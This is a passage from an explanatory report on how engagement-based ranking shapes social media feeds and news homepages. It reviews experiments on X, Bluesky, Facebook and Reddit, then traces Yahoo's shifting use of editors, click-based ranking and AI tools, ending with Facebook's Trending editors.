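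Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but wanted its political tweets less. Milli and colleagues compare this with experiments inside Twitter, in which the engagement feed made people spend more time on the site, and conclude that the algorithm serves what users do rather than what they say they want. For political tweets this is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete, because the extra time was for the whole feed, where participants also said they slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets. Showing a real conflict over politics would require measuring how long people spend on political tweets in each feed.

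The audit took snapshots, so it can't show how months of using a ranked feed affect people. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, including those they might have scrolled past. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them. This may have made the two feeds look more alike than they otherwise would.

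### The cost of ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also tested an obvious remedy by using the survey answers to simulate a third feed, which nobody scrolled through. They pooled the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated, scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores.

Tweets in the feed based on readers' stated preferences were less angry, sad and anxious than those in the engagement feed, and happier. They were also less partisan and contained fewer attacks, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and almost all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A left-leaning reader gets this result by saying no to a polite conservative's tweet and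 yes to one mocking conservatives. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

Because there were only three possible answers, many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they favoured the less hostile tweets instead, the feed had far fewer attacks than the engagement feed or the chronological one, and did not show readers more of their own side. The pool of tweets was tiny, though, and Twitter's engagement ranking had supplied about half of it. A platform choosing from thousands of tweets might find civil posts from the other side that a reader would welcome.

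### What the ranking promotes on X and Bluesky

Later that year, after Elon Musk had renamed Twitter X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a larger experiment on the platform (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). To see what the algorithm promoted, they had several hundred participants run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each setting, which yielded about 268,500 posts from each feed.

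| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. News organisations' share of the feed fell by 58 per cent, while activists and entertainers gained. The ranking therefore moved readers away from organisations that employ editors, though this doesn't prove that quality fell, since both news organisations and activists can post good or bad work.

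Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, repeated the comparison without human readers. For 24 days from the US presidential election of November 2024, they ran 1,120 accounts on X, each controlled by a language model playing one of 14 invented Americans. The model read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, open the replies or move on. Across more than 200,000 impressions, the algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. The effect varied a good deal with the account's politics. The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts for both left- and right-leaning accounts, but suppressed left-leaning posts for right-leaning accounts. Because the researchers fixed each character in advance, they could compare accounts that behaved alike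 but had a different stated age, gender or location. However, a language model's likes may not match a person's, and the method cannot measure how a feed makes people feel.

None of the studies of X can isolate engagement as the cause, because X's ranking also reflects filters, business rules and its owner's wishes. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the owner's wishes. The data on X also date from 2023 and 2024, and X now ranks posts with a different model.

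Bluesky, a smaller network, allowed a cleaner test because outsiders can build feeds for it. William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues wrote the ranking algorithms themselves, so they knew what each was maximising. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to an engagement feed, a chronological feed or a third design for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), moral outrage and political content were about 37 per cent more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more common after it. The third design, which gave less prominence to toxic posts and frequent posters, reduced users' exposure to toxicity and outrage compared with the engagement feed. Bluesky's users lean left and the test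 was short, but it is the best evidence available that ranking for engagement is enough on its own to promote outrage.

It is less certain why these systems would favour outrage. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues as causal evidence that toxic content attracts engagement. Engagement rates in one experiment on X suggest that this may not hold for every kind of hostile post.

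### Unreliable sources and the 2020 election

Anger and inaccuracy don't always rise together. The largest experiment on this point took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, with the cooperation of their owner, Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of users to chronological feeds and left the rest with the usual algorithms. The experiment included 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

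People with chronological feeds spent far less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, which fits the results from Twitter and Bluesky. But they saw 15 per cent more political content and 69 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often and does not demote poor sources, which probably explains part of the difference.

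Critics later objected that those months were unusual. Around the election, Meta introduced emergency measures to limit the spread of misleading posts, which changed the algorithm the researchers were testing against. If the measures worked, the normal feed contained fewer misleading posts than usual, and the chronological feed looked worse by comparison than it would have in another year. Random assignment still makes the test fair for autumn 2020, but the 69 per cent figure would then describe an algorithm that was both maximising engagement and suppressing doubtful sources. The experiment can't separate these effects, so it shows that a ranked feed can contain less unreliable material than an unranked one, but not that engagement ranking was the reason.

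By contrast, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites audits by Corsi in 2024 and by Ye and colleagues in 2025 as evidence that X amplifies low-credibility and political content. The two platforms applied different rules to low-credibility sources, so there is no reason to expect the same result from both.

Readers' responses to an unreliable article can also change its rank. *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* describes an experiment in a world news group on Reddit, where users vote posts up or down. Messages encouraged readers to fact-check articles from outlets that were often inaccurate. The articles then got lower vote scores and sank far enough to disappear from most readers' view. The researcher and the community had expected the messages to backfire, because more comments might lead Reddit's algorithm to promote the articles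 further. This was a single experiment, and it relied on readers' votes, which a click log doesn't record.

### Changes in what people think

Political scientists call dislike of the other party affective polarisation, and usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the researchers on the Facebook and Instagram experiment expected a chronological feed to reduce polarisation on political issues. They found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes, although the content of the feeds changed substantially.

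The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues offers one explanation. They paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

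Turning the algorithm off had no measurable effect on users' politics, as on Facebook, but turning it on shifted an overall index of their opinions on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed with the chronological feed. The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

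Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Users new to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it introduced, so they keep seeing much of the same content. If the same happened on Facebook, the null result of 2020 measured the effect of leaving an algorithm after years of exposure, not the effect of the exposure itself. Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't observe, and may react more strongly to an algorithm. The study is also weakened by its reliance on most participants to self-report whether they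 had kept to the assigned setting, and about 85 per cent said they mostly had.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of content in participants' X feeds. Their work, published in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension that intercepted each feed and passed it to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and biased treatment of facts. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarising and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

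The experiment ran in summer 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it pushed polarising posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group. People who saw fewer polarising posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals only just exclude zero. The two effects are surprisingly similar in size, given that exposure fell by 91 per cent in the first group and rose by only 23 per cent in the second. Adding a few polarising posts may have as much effect as removing nearly all of them, but the intervals are so wide that the similarity could be chance.

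Piccardi and colleagues show how polarising posts affect people, but not that engagement ranking selects such posts. In their data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but polarising political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking these users' feeds by engagement would therefore tend to show them more politics, but there is no obvious reason it would favour polarising political posts over moderate ones.

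Stray and colleagues tested alternatives to the platforms' rankings for much longer. Their browser extension altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 American users from September 2024 to February 2025. A control group kept the default ranking and the rest got one of five new ones. One ranking promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts, and another did the same while also demoting insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes, and a fourth replaced them with ones likely to interest both parties. The last added articles from 95 credible news sources, up to 15 per cent of the feed.

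Across the five rankings, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, but the effect on the researchers' full index of polarisation was only 0.027 standard deviations. Only two rankings had a statistically significant effect individually, the one that demoted outrage as well as promoting constructive posts and the one that added news. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so participants still saw plenty of unaltered feeds. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the project's own commentary, argues that a platform adopting such a ranking would see larger effects, because less polarised users share less polarising material and creators would adapt to the new incentives. This argument is reasonable, but the experiment couldn't test it.

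The commentary attributes the contrast with the Meta study mostly to the algorithms tested. Putting posts in time order removes a ranking's good effects along with its bad ones, as the rise in untrustworthy content shows. A ranking designed to reduce hostility has fewer effects that cancel out, so a change in attitudes is easier to detect.

### Whether users are worse off

More hostile content does not always change how people behave. On Bluesky, the engagement feed led people to see their own network as more hostile to the other party and to underestimate how much others disapproved of toxic posts, but it did not significantly change how they posted, liked or shared.

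The clearest harm to users is a brief rise in anger and sadness. In the experiment on X, people rated how they felt at that moment from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed. Removing polarising posts lowered anger by about 5 points and sadness by nearly 4, and adding them raised both by similar amounts. Surveys after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning X's algorithm on or off had no effect on well-being, and Stray and colleagues found none from their alternative rankings over six months.

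Improving a feed's content can also make users enjoy it less. Stray and colleagues asked participants about good and bad experiences on the platforms, and the answers were slightly worse under the new rankings, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from the rankings that challenged stereotypes or added vetted news. The news ranking reduced polarisation more than any other, but it didn't significantly improve people's knowledge of the news and had one of the worst scores for experience. The researchers don't know why it scored badly, but they note that bad news is unpleasant and that the added posts came from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. The ranking that demoted outrage caused no significant decline in experience. On Bluesky, users of the feed that demoted toxic posts reported enjoying the site more after the election than users of the engagement feed did.

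Platforms may lose little by making such changes. The rankings tested by Stray and colleagues reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. The preprint by Piccardi and colleagues reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The increase on X, achieved by outsiders with a browser extension, suggests that X's own ranking wasn't already maximising the time users spent there.

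### What applies to an edited homepage

Anyone can post on a social network, but a homepage that takes its articles from vetted publishers has already excluded most of the material these experiments measured, such as personal abuse, antidemocratic rants and stories from sites that invent them. The homepage's editors can't infer anything about their own page from the rise in untrustworthy content under Facebook's chronological feed. The percentages from Bluesky don't apply to their page either, because the pool of items to choose from is so different.

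The tendency to promote sensational content probably does carry over to a news homepage with vetted sources. On Bluesky, the researchers changed only the ranking, and the feed filled with posts that people react to. A vetted pool still contains both budget analysis and celebrity divorces, and a ranking can move impressions from one to the other without admitting any bad sources. The closest parallel is the shift on X from news organisations to entertainers, although on a homepage the shift would be between articles, perhaps from the same newspaper. None of the experiments measured this directly, because they classified posts by hostility, politics or type of account, not by whether a headline exaggerated what was in the article.

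The Twitter audit found its largest effect on anger, but that result is the least safe to apply to click-maximising systems. Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and retweets, which people may use to vent anger in public. In the Upworthy headline tests, sad words attracted clicks but angry words had no clear effect. A homepage that ranks by clicks alone might therefore become gloomier or more trivial without becoming angrier.

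Asking readers what they want should be just as feasible on a homepage, but the problem that Milli and colleagues found should also arise there if the page is personalised, because readers could use their answers to screen out politicians they dislike. No single reader's answers could do this on a front page that is the same for everyone. New follows on X had a lasting effect that has no exact equivalent on sites where readers don't follow accounts. A record of past clicks might have a similar effect, since it would continue to shape a reader's page after the ranking that produced those clicks had gone, but these experiments didn't test that.

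A chronological feed is also the wrong comparison for a homepage, because few editors put the newest article at the top. A more useful experiment would randomly assign visitors to see the same articles in either an editor's order or a click-based order, much as one German news site has compared an editor with an algorithm. It would record which kinds of article gained impressions, which order got more clicks, and which left readers more satisfied.

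## Yahoo's homepage: editors, algorithms and the AI-curated experiment

Yahoo's homepage has combined human editors with a click-based recommender since 2008. In the early years editors picked every item the software could show, watched the results all day and overruled the ranking when they thought a story mattered. By 2016 the company had cut the homepage editing staff far below its peak. The chief executive who arrived in 2021 has said the page he inherited had drifted towards clickbait. This sequence fits the idea that click ranking needs human supervision but doesn't prove it, because the public accounts contain few measurements and much else was changing at Yahoo in the same years.

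### A pool chosen by hand

Yahoo's research laboratories developed the Content Optimization and Relevance Engine (C.O.R.E.) to rank stories for the Today Module, the four-article panel on which Yahoo's researchers also tested LinUCB. In 2008 the candidate pool held 16 live articles. Trained editors chose all of them and periodically added a few new ones. Part of their job was to keep the pool consistent with what the researchers called the site's "voice".

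By 2011 the pool had grown to between 50 and 100 "packages". *How Yahoo Got To A Billion Clicks* (Boyd, 2011), a journalist's account of a day with the homepage team, describes a package as everything a visitor saw of a story before clicking: a photograph, a headline, some text and a few links to related stories. C.O.R.E. couldn't search articles from Yahoo or its partners for more material, and considered only what the editors supplied.

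The pool was a safeguard even when nobody was watching the ranking. If the editors rejected a misleading story about a celebrity's illness, C.O.R.E. could not measure its click rate, even if one visitor in ten would have clicked on it. The editors also put the packages together, so they controlled the headline and the picture. If they had checked only the articles, a sober report could have appeared under a lurid headline.

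The small pool also helped. In the earlier bell-curve model, the most clickable item has an expected sensational pull of 3.2 in a pool of 16, 4.5 in a pool of 100 and 6.9 in a pool of 10,000. These figures assume that nobody has screened the items. Editors who reject the most sensational candidates lower the figures further, because the ranking can't select items they have removed.

Approving packages also let a few people supervise far more pages than they could look at. Boyd reports that C.O.R.E. generated 45,000 versions of the Today Module every five minutes. Fifty packages can fill four positions in about 5.5 million ways. An editor who had approved all fifty knew that every version contained only approved items, without having to check each one.

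However, the editors' approval didn't control the mix of packages each visitor saw. If 10 of the 50 packages were about celebrities, choosing at random would give celebrities 20 per cent of impressions, but a visitor who usually clicked on them might see four at once. An editor could detect this only after the ranking had run, by checking how often each topic appeared.

### How large the gains were

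Yahoo credited C.O.R.E. with a large rise in clicks. Boyd reports a 270 per cent increase among American users in the two years after the personalised system went live. Battelle Media's *Yahoo visualizes its content core* (2012) quotes a company release giving a 300 per cent rise in the homepage's click-through rate. A blog post titled *Yahoo* (2012), apparently a copy of the company's text, reports that people clicked four times as often as before.

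| Account | Measure | Baseline | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd, August 2011 | Clicks on the Today Module by US users | 2009 | 270% |
| *Yahoo*, February 2012 | How often people click on the Today Module | 2008 | Fourfold, or 300% |
| Battelle Media, February 2012 | Click-through rate of the homepage | Start of C.O.R.E., undated | 300% |

The figures are similar but measure different things. Total clicks rise when more people visit, but a click-through rate doesn't necessarily. The baselines also differ, perhaps because Yahoo introduced ranking in 2008 and personalised it in 2009. Trade publications repeated some of Yahoo's numbers, including Search Engine Watch's *Yahoo content behaviorally targets success* (2011) and Digiday's *Inside Yahoo's Content Algorithm*. This doesn't confirm the numbers, because they all came from Yahoo.

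In 2011 the module averaged a billion clicks a month in the United States. The homepage had 35 million visitors a day, so that is roughly one click per visitor per day. If clicks rose 270 per cent to reach a billion a month, they started at about 270 million.

It is unclear how much of the rise came from the ranking, because comparing two dates also includes the effects of anything else that changed between them. The replay tests allow a rough estimate. In them, LinUCB got about 1.8 times as many clicks as a random choice from the editors' pool, while a rise of 270 per cent means 3.7 times as many. Even if Yahoo's editors had chosen no better than chance before C.O.R.E., a ranking as good as LinUCB would have raised clicks by only about 80 per cent, and something else would have had to double them again.

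Later versions of C.O.R.E. may have ranked better than LinUCB, and growth in traffic may account for some of the difference. Boyd gives part of the credit to the editors, who learned from the click data how to make packages that people would click on. The 270 per cent therefore came from an algorithm and a newsroom both pursuing clicks, and a publisher that installed only the algorithm shouldn't expect the same result.

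### The dashboard and the override

C.O.R.E. tested new packages on a random sample of visitors and used their clicks to rank every package for each kind of visitor. It used age and gender where Yahoo knew them, the places a person had visited on Yahoo before, and the stories they had already seen on that visit. In Boyd's example, a package might go to women aged 35 to 44 in Peoria but not to men of the same age there. The editors monitored the results continuously on a dashboard. On the day of Boyd's visit, C.O.R.E. predicted that a story about the hockey player Derek Boogaard, who had died unexpectedly that spring, would do well with women, and the dashboard showed that it did.

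President Obama was due to speak that evening about withdrawing troops from Afghanistan. C.O.R.E. predicted that a story about the speech would do very badly, and the dashboard showed that few visitors were clicking on it. The editors overrode C.O.R.E. so that every visitor to the homepage would see the story at least once, and Yahoo accepted the loss of clicks.

C.O.R.E. had correctly forecast that the story would get few clicks. The click figures on the dashboard couldn't show the editors that something was wrong, because a trivial story that bores people and an important one that they ignore can have the same low click rate. The editors judged, as they would have without a dashboard, that a president's announcement about a war belongs on a national homepage. The dashboard showed them that visitors weren't choosing the story for themselves, and the override allowed them to do something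 about it.

Yahoo probably lost only a modest number of clicks by showing the speech. If all 35 million of the day's visitors saw it once, and 1 per cent clicked on it when 5 per cent would have clicked on the story it displaced, Yahoo would have lost 1.4 million clicks, about 4 per cent of the module's average daily total. The two click rates are invented, but a loss of that size would help explain why a company could tolerate overriding the ranking for one or two stories a day.

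In this case the editors promoted a story that visitors were ignoring. Boyd does not describe them removing a popular story for being sensational, and the release that Battelle Media quotes describes the override only as a way to ensure that people see certain stories. The editors had selected every story in the pool, so they may seldom have needed to remove one. Even so, the 2011 episode is good evidence that editors noticed when the ranking neglected important news, but only weak evidence that they caught sensational content.

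### Editors who learned from the clicks

The dashboard also changed what the editors chose. They learned that baby boomers liked music as well as stories about health and retirement, that teenagers clicked on parenting stories, and that men were sometimes interested in fashion. Months before the wedding of Prince William and Kate Middleton in 2011, they noticed growing interest in the bride's sister, Pippa, and were ready when the day came. "All weekend long we went Pippa-crazy," said Liz Lufkin, who ran the team and had been a deputy managing editor at two newspapers.

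The editors also used the data for serious news. After a gunman shot Congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in January 2011, they tested several angles on the story, and the one about the aide who had tried to save her attracted the most interest. Boyd remarks that the *New York Times* might not have led with that angle. The story was still about the shooting, and it may have drawn readers who would have skipped a plain report.

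Lufkin said her team kept watching the Afghanistan story after the override so that they could do better next time, "not to sensationalize it, but to make it more relevant". The click data couldn't help them avoid sensationalism, so the editors had to rely on their own restraint.

An editor-chosen pool is an independent check only to the extent that the editors choose by something other than expected clicks. If they select packages because the data predict high click rates, the ranking picks the most clickable items from a pool already chosen for clickability. Staff at The Verge adapted to Yahoo's algorithm from outside when they worked out that it favoured fish, and Yahoo's own editors could do the same with far better data.

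Raghu Ramakrishnan, then Yahoo's chief scientist for search and cloud platforms, saw the exchange as a strength. He told Boyd that the company had decided from the beginning not to make everything algorithmic, and wanted editors to use the data to make smarter decisions in real time. The Afghanistan override shows that, at least in 2011, the editors were still willing to lose clicks to uphold their own standards.

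### The dispute of 2016

Within two years Yahoo was spending heavily on its own journalism, and its chief executive, Marissa Mayer, wanted well-known names. According to Sarah Ellison's 2016 article for *Vanity Fair*, which VideoNuze reproduces, Mayer hired the television presenter Katie Couric in late 2013, reportedly for more than $5 million a year. Yahoo also recruited Megan Liberman from the *New York Times* to edit Yahoo News, as well as the paper's technology columnist, David Pogue, and its political reporter Matt Bai.

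A contract with Yahoo did not guarantee a prominent place on its homepage. In February 2016, Vindu Goel reported in the *New York Times* that the editors of Yahoo's digital magazines "were constantly fighting" with the people who ran the page to get their work displayed (quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*, 2016). The homepage editors relied on reader data and algorithms, and they preferred articles licensed from other sites because those drew more traffic.

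In this dispute, the people in charge of the page chose stories on the same basis as the algorithm, by how much traffic they drew. A publisher that keeps editors but has them pursue clicks may end up with much the same page as one that leaves the choice to software.

Goel's report is more about power at Yahoo than about the quality of the articles. The licensed articles may have been better than the ones they displaced, and the magazine editors naturally wanted their own work to be prominent. A famous journalist's column drew less traffic than an article from another site, but that doesn't make the other article sensational.

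Celebrity news drew sharper complaints. By then Yahoo had cut the homepage editing staff "way back from its peak", Ellison wrote in a passage that appears in Quartz's *Humans are losing the battle against Kardashian-loving algorithms*, and the page depended less and less on human intervention. The engineers, who had lost colleagues too, insisted that the algorithm kept improving and gave users what they actually wanted, whatever the New York media might think.

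Stareable's *Yahoo tried to be a media company*, a commentary on the company's strategy, quotes a Yahoo employee's response to people who complained of seeing too much Kim Kardashian. The employee said the page adapted to each person's habits, so "let's stop lying that you are not clicking on it".

It is a fair reply to someone who clicks on celebrity stories and blames the page for showing more of them. It is less convincing as a general defence, because C.O.R.E. also estimated a reader's interest from the behaviour of groups. According to the *Yahoo* post, it measured clicks "within different segments of the population". A woman of 30 who had never clicked on a Kardashian story could therefore have seen one because other women of 30 had clicked on such stories. The system would also have needed to show her a few before it could detect that she ignored them.

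A reader who clicks on gossip and also complains about it may be sincere in both, like the party guest with the potato chips. Yahoo's journalists also objected that the company was paying millions to be taken seriously, and that a homepage full of gossip could undermine that effort even if every reader clicked on it willingly.

Yahoo could have tested part of the employee's claim by checking its existing data for how often people who complained had clicked on celebrity stories. The accounts of the dispute include neither such a test nor a figure for the share of the page that went to celebrities.

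### The drift towards clickbait

Jim Lanzone became Yahoo's chief executive in September 2021, when the private equity firm Apollo completed its purchase of the company from Verizon. He told The Verge in March 2026 that the homepage his team inherited "had drifted over the years towards being a more clickbait newsfeed". In his view, it had moved away from being a portal, a starting page that combines services such as mail and search with links to news and other sites.

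Lanzone had "a lot of empathy" for how this had happened. He traced it to June 2000, when Yahoo began paying Google to run its search. Yahoo then spent years as a struggling public company, competing first with Google and later with Facebook, and found it hard to make the right choices. He mentioned neither C.O.R.E. nor the cuts to the editing staff in this explanation.

A shortage of money could have caused both the cuts and the drift, so the cuts may not be to blame even though they came first. A company in financial trouble saves on salaries, and it also pushes for more clicks because more page views bring in more advertising. Lanzone's account fits this explanation better than one in which the loss of the editors was decisive. If this explanation is right, rehiring the editors would have done little good unless Yahoo had also changed the page's purpose.

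Native advertising, paid items that look like articles, may also have contributed to the impression of clickbait. Lanzone said he closed Yahoo's declining native advertising business and handed the work to another company, Taboola. He didn't link it to the clickbait, but visitors may not notice which lurid headlines are ads, so ads can make a homepage's news recommendations look more sensational than they are.

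Lanzone also had a motive to criticise the old homepage, because he was promoting his own version, which would look better by comparison. He called the old page "clickbait" but gave no figures to support this. On the other hand, he was criticising a product that carries his company's name, which chief executives don't often volunteer to do.

Yahoo's records could probably show which explanation is right. The company would need the number of homepage editors each year, its targets for clicks or revenue, and ratings of old homepages by people who didn't know their dates. If sensational items became more common after each cut in staff while the targets stayed the same, lack of supervision would be the likelier cause. If they became more common when the targets rose and staffing was steady, the fault would lie with the targets.

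### The AI-curated experiment

A more direct test would let an AI system curate the homepage on its own for a random half of visitors while editors continued to run it for the other half. A useful account would include which articles the system could choose from, what it maximised and which stories rose as a result. It would also include who noticed any problem and whether a dashboard or a new stage of human review followed.

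Two Yahoo executives have described the company's use of AI in detail. Brooke Siegel, vice president of content at Yahoo News, presented its work to a journalism symposium in 2025, and ISOJ's *Beyond the Hype* is the transcript. Kat Downs Mulder, who runs Yahoo News and the homepage, gave an interview to the podcast The Rebooting in early 2026. Neither mentions a trial in which AI curated the homepage unaided, so the stories the system could choose from, its objective, the stories it promoted, the person who noticed and the response all remain undisclosed. Their accounts do not support the claim that an AI-curated Yahoo homepage filled with sensational articles until human monitors caught the problem.

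What such a trial could show depends on the missing details. An AI system limited to 50 packages from the editors could at worst give some of them too much space, while one with access to all partners' articles could promote things no editor had seen. If the page built from the larger pool turned out worse than an edited one, the cause might be the pool, the objective or the lack of an override. To separate these causes, Yahoo would have to change one at a time, for example by keeping the editors' pool and removing only their power to intervene.

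In Yahoo's documented history, the homepage came closest to running without editors after the staff cuts, but it still had some. The Afghanistan override is the clearest recorded case of a person correcting the ranking, and Lanzone's remark is the clearest admission that the page had deteriorated. Neither includes a comparison with a page that ran without people.

### Artifact and the editors' new work

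In April 2024 Yahoo bought Artifact, a news app from Instagram's founders, Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger. Media Minute's *AI Acquisition* quotes the journalist Casey Newton, who wrote when Artifact launched that its software would mainly measure how long people spent reading about various subjects, rather than what drew the most clicks and comments. Systrom and Krieger had announced that they were closing the app, and Lanzone said in Fast Company's *How Yahoo built AI-driven content discovery into its revamped news app* that he got in touch as soon as he read the news.

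Yahoo put its logo on Artifact's app and built the new Yahoo News app from there, rather than absorbing Artifact into its own product, as large companies usually do with small purchases. Lanzone told The Verge that Artifact was an excellent product with a very small audience, and that by buying it Yahoo was admitting its existing news product wasn't good enough.

The programme notes to Newsroom Robots' *Kat Downs Mulder*, a podcast episode from March 2026, confirm that Yahoo kept Artifact's preference for reading time over clicks, and mention a move towards measuring session time and retention (whether people come back). Unlike C.O.R.E.'s clicks, retention can show that readers are leaving. None of these accounts gives the engine's formula, so it may still include clicks.

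The accounts link the engine more clearly to the app than to the homepage. Yahoo (2024) presented the app that June together with a new homepage, and listed clickbait flagging among the app's features. Siegel told the symposium that the app's new algorithm had greatly increased the time each user spent. The size of the increase is somewhat uncertain because, in the ISOJ transcript, she first says 165 per cent and then seems to correct it to 65.

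Even the lower figure is a big rise. But the engine reportedly favours reading time, so the result shows that it works as intended, much as C.O.R.E.'s 270 per cent rise in clicks did. Siegel described no comparison group and gave no figures for satisfaction or return visits.

The supply of articles has grown even more than the reading time. Siegel said that tens of thousands of articles enter Yahoo's pipeline every day, compared with the 16 that were live on the Today Module in 2008. At two minutes each, an editor would need 667 hours to review 20,000 articles. Yahoo now has more than a thousand publishing partners, and Mulder told The Rebooting that the content is vetted. Approving a publisher is a coarser check than approving a package, because respectable newspapers also run celebrity gossip and some overblown headlines.

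Editors still choose the most prominent news. Software scans thousands of stories, identifies a topic that is attracting coverage and passes the group of articles to an editor, who decides which articles, publishers and angles to use. The selection appears at the top of the app. Siegel presented this as the part that gives readers what they need to know. In 2011 the editors had to overrule C.O.R.E. to show everybody a presidential speech, whereas the app has a permanent place for such stories.

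Below the top stories, people influence the feed less directly. Siegel said that editors help train the personalisation algorithm to identify the right publishers for a given story. They have also trained a separate AI system on Yahoo's standards. It checks incoming articles and sends any that may fall short to editors, who decide whether to publish them or look into them further.

The flagging system might work like this, with invented numbers. Of 20,000 articles in a day, 400 fall below Yahoo's standards. The software flags 360 of those (90 per cent) and wrongly flags 196 of the other 19,600 (1 per cent). Editors then have 556 articles to judge instead of 20,000, a workload a small team could manage. The 40 poor articles the software missed go into the pool unreviewed. If they are unusually good at holding attention, the recommender may show them to many people.

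This reverses the rule that protected the page in 2008, when an editor had to approve every article before it could appear. As Siegel describes the flagging system, editors review only the articles that the software flags. The change was probably unavoidable with so many articles, but it makes the page's standards depend on how often the software misses a problem, and Siegel gave no figure for that.

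The app also shows "key takeaways", a few bullet points that software draws from the article. Siegel compared them to a film trailer and said readers engaged more with stories that had them. They could help readers quickly tell when an article they have opened is disappointing. By her description, though, they summarise a story the reader has already chosen, so they can't prevent a click on a misleading headline.

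Yahoo is now looking beyond publishers for homepage content. Mulder said that about 200 independent creators were publishing on Yahoo, mostly on lifestyle subjects, and producing about four times as much as a year before. Yahoo recruits some of them and others apply. Visitors to the homepage can also choose a new feed with more video, where they can react to stories and share them. These additions make the page more like the social media feeds on which researchers have tested engagement ranking. Creators publish on Yahoo much as its other partners do, and Mulder did not say whether an editor sees their work before it can appear on the homepage.

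## What happened when other news services relied less on editors

Yahoo cut its homepage editing staff over several years, which makes the effect hard to isolate. Facebook dismissed the editors of its Trending list in one afternoon in August 2016, and false and lewd items appeared on the list within days. At a German news site, an algorithm that took over one place on the homepage got slightly more clicks from returning readers than the editors did. That algorithm chose from about 80 articles that editors had already put on the page, while Facebook's software could pick up anything its users were posting about.

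### What Facebook's editors did

Facebook launched Trending, a short list of topics beside the main feed, in January 2014. Its software looked for sudden rises in the number of posts about a subject, rather than in clicks. Contractors then reviewed the results. In a letter to Senator John Thune, Facebook (2016) said they rejected as many as half of the topics because they made no sense or duplicated others. The topic "#lunch", for example, rose every day around noon although nothing had happened.

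The reviewers also made up for things the count missed. Because the software detected only increases in discussion, it missed subjects that people kept discussing heavily for a long time. Reviewers therefore manually added "Ferguson", a topic about the shooting of the Missouri teenager Michael Brown. They could also give a topic a slight boost if it led the coverage on five of ten large news sites, and a bigger one if it led on all ten. Facebook had used its strongest boost only for the terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels, and even that boost didn't guarantee that every user would see the topic.

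### The accusations of bias

In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published accusations by former Trending contractors. According to Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news*, they said they had been told to add some stories by hand, and that the Trending list routinely left out conservative topics that were popular on Facebook. Thune, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Facebook to explain. The committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations* also mentions a concern that Facebook might have misled users by describing the list as the work of an objective algorithm.

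Facebook examined more than 3,000 review decisions and found that reviewers approved liberal and conservative topics at virtually identical rates. It reported no systematic bias but couldn't exclude isolated cases. However, the company was investigating itself, and equal approval rates don't rule out bias. If one side's topics included more real news, equal rates would mean that reviewers had been stricter with that side.

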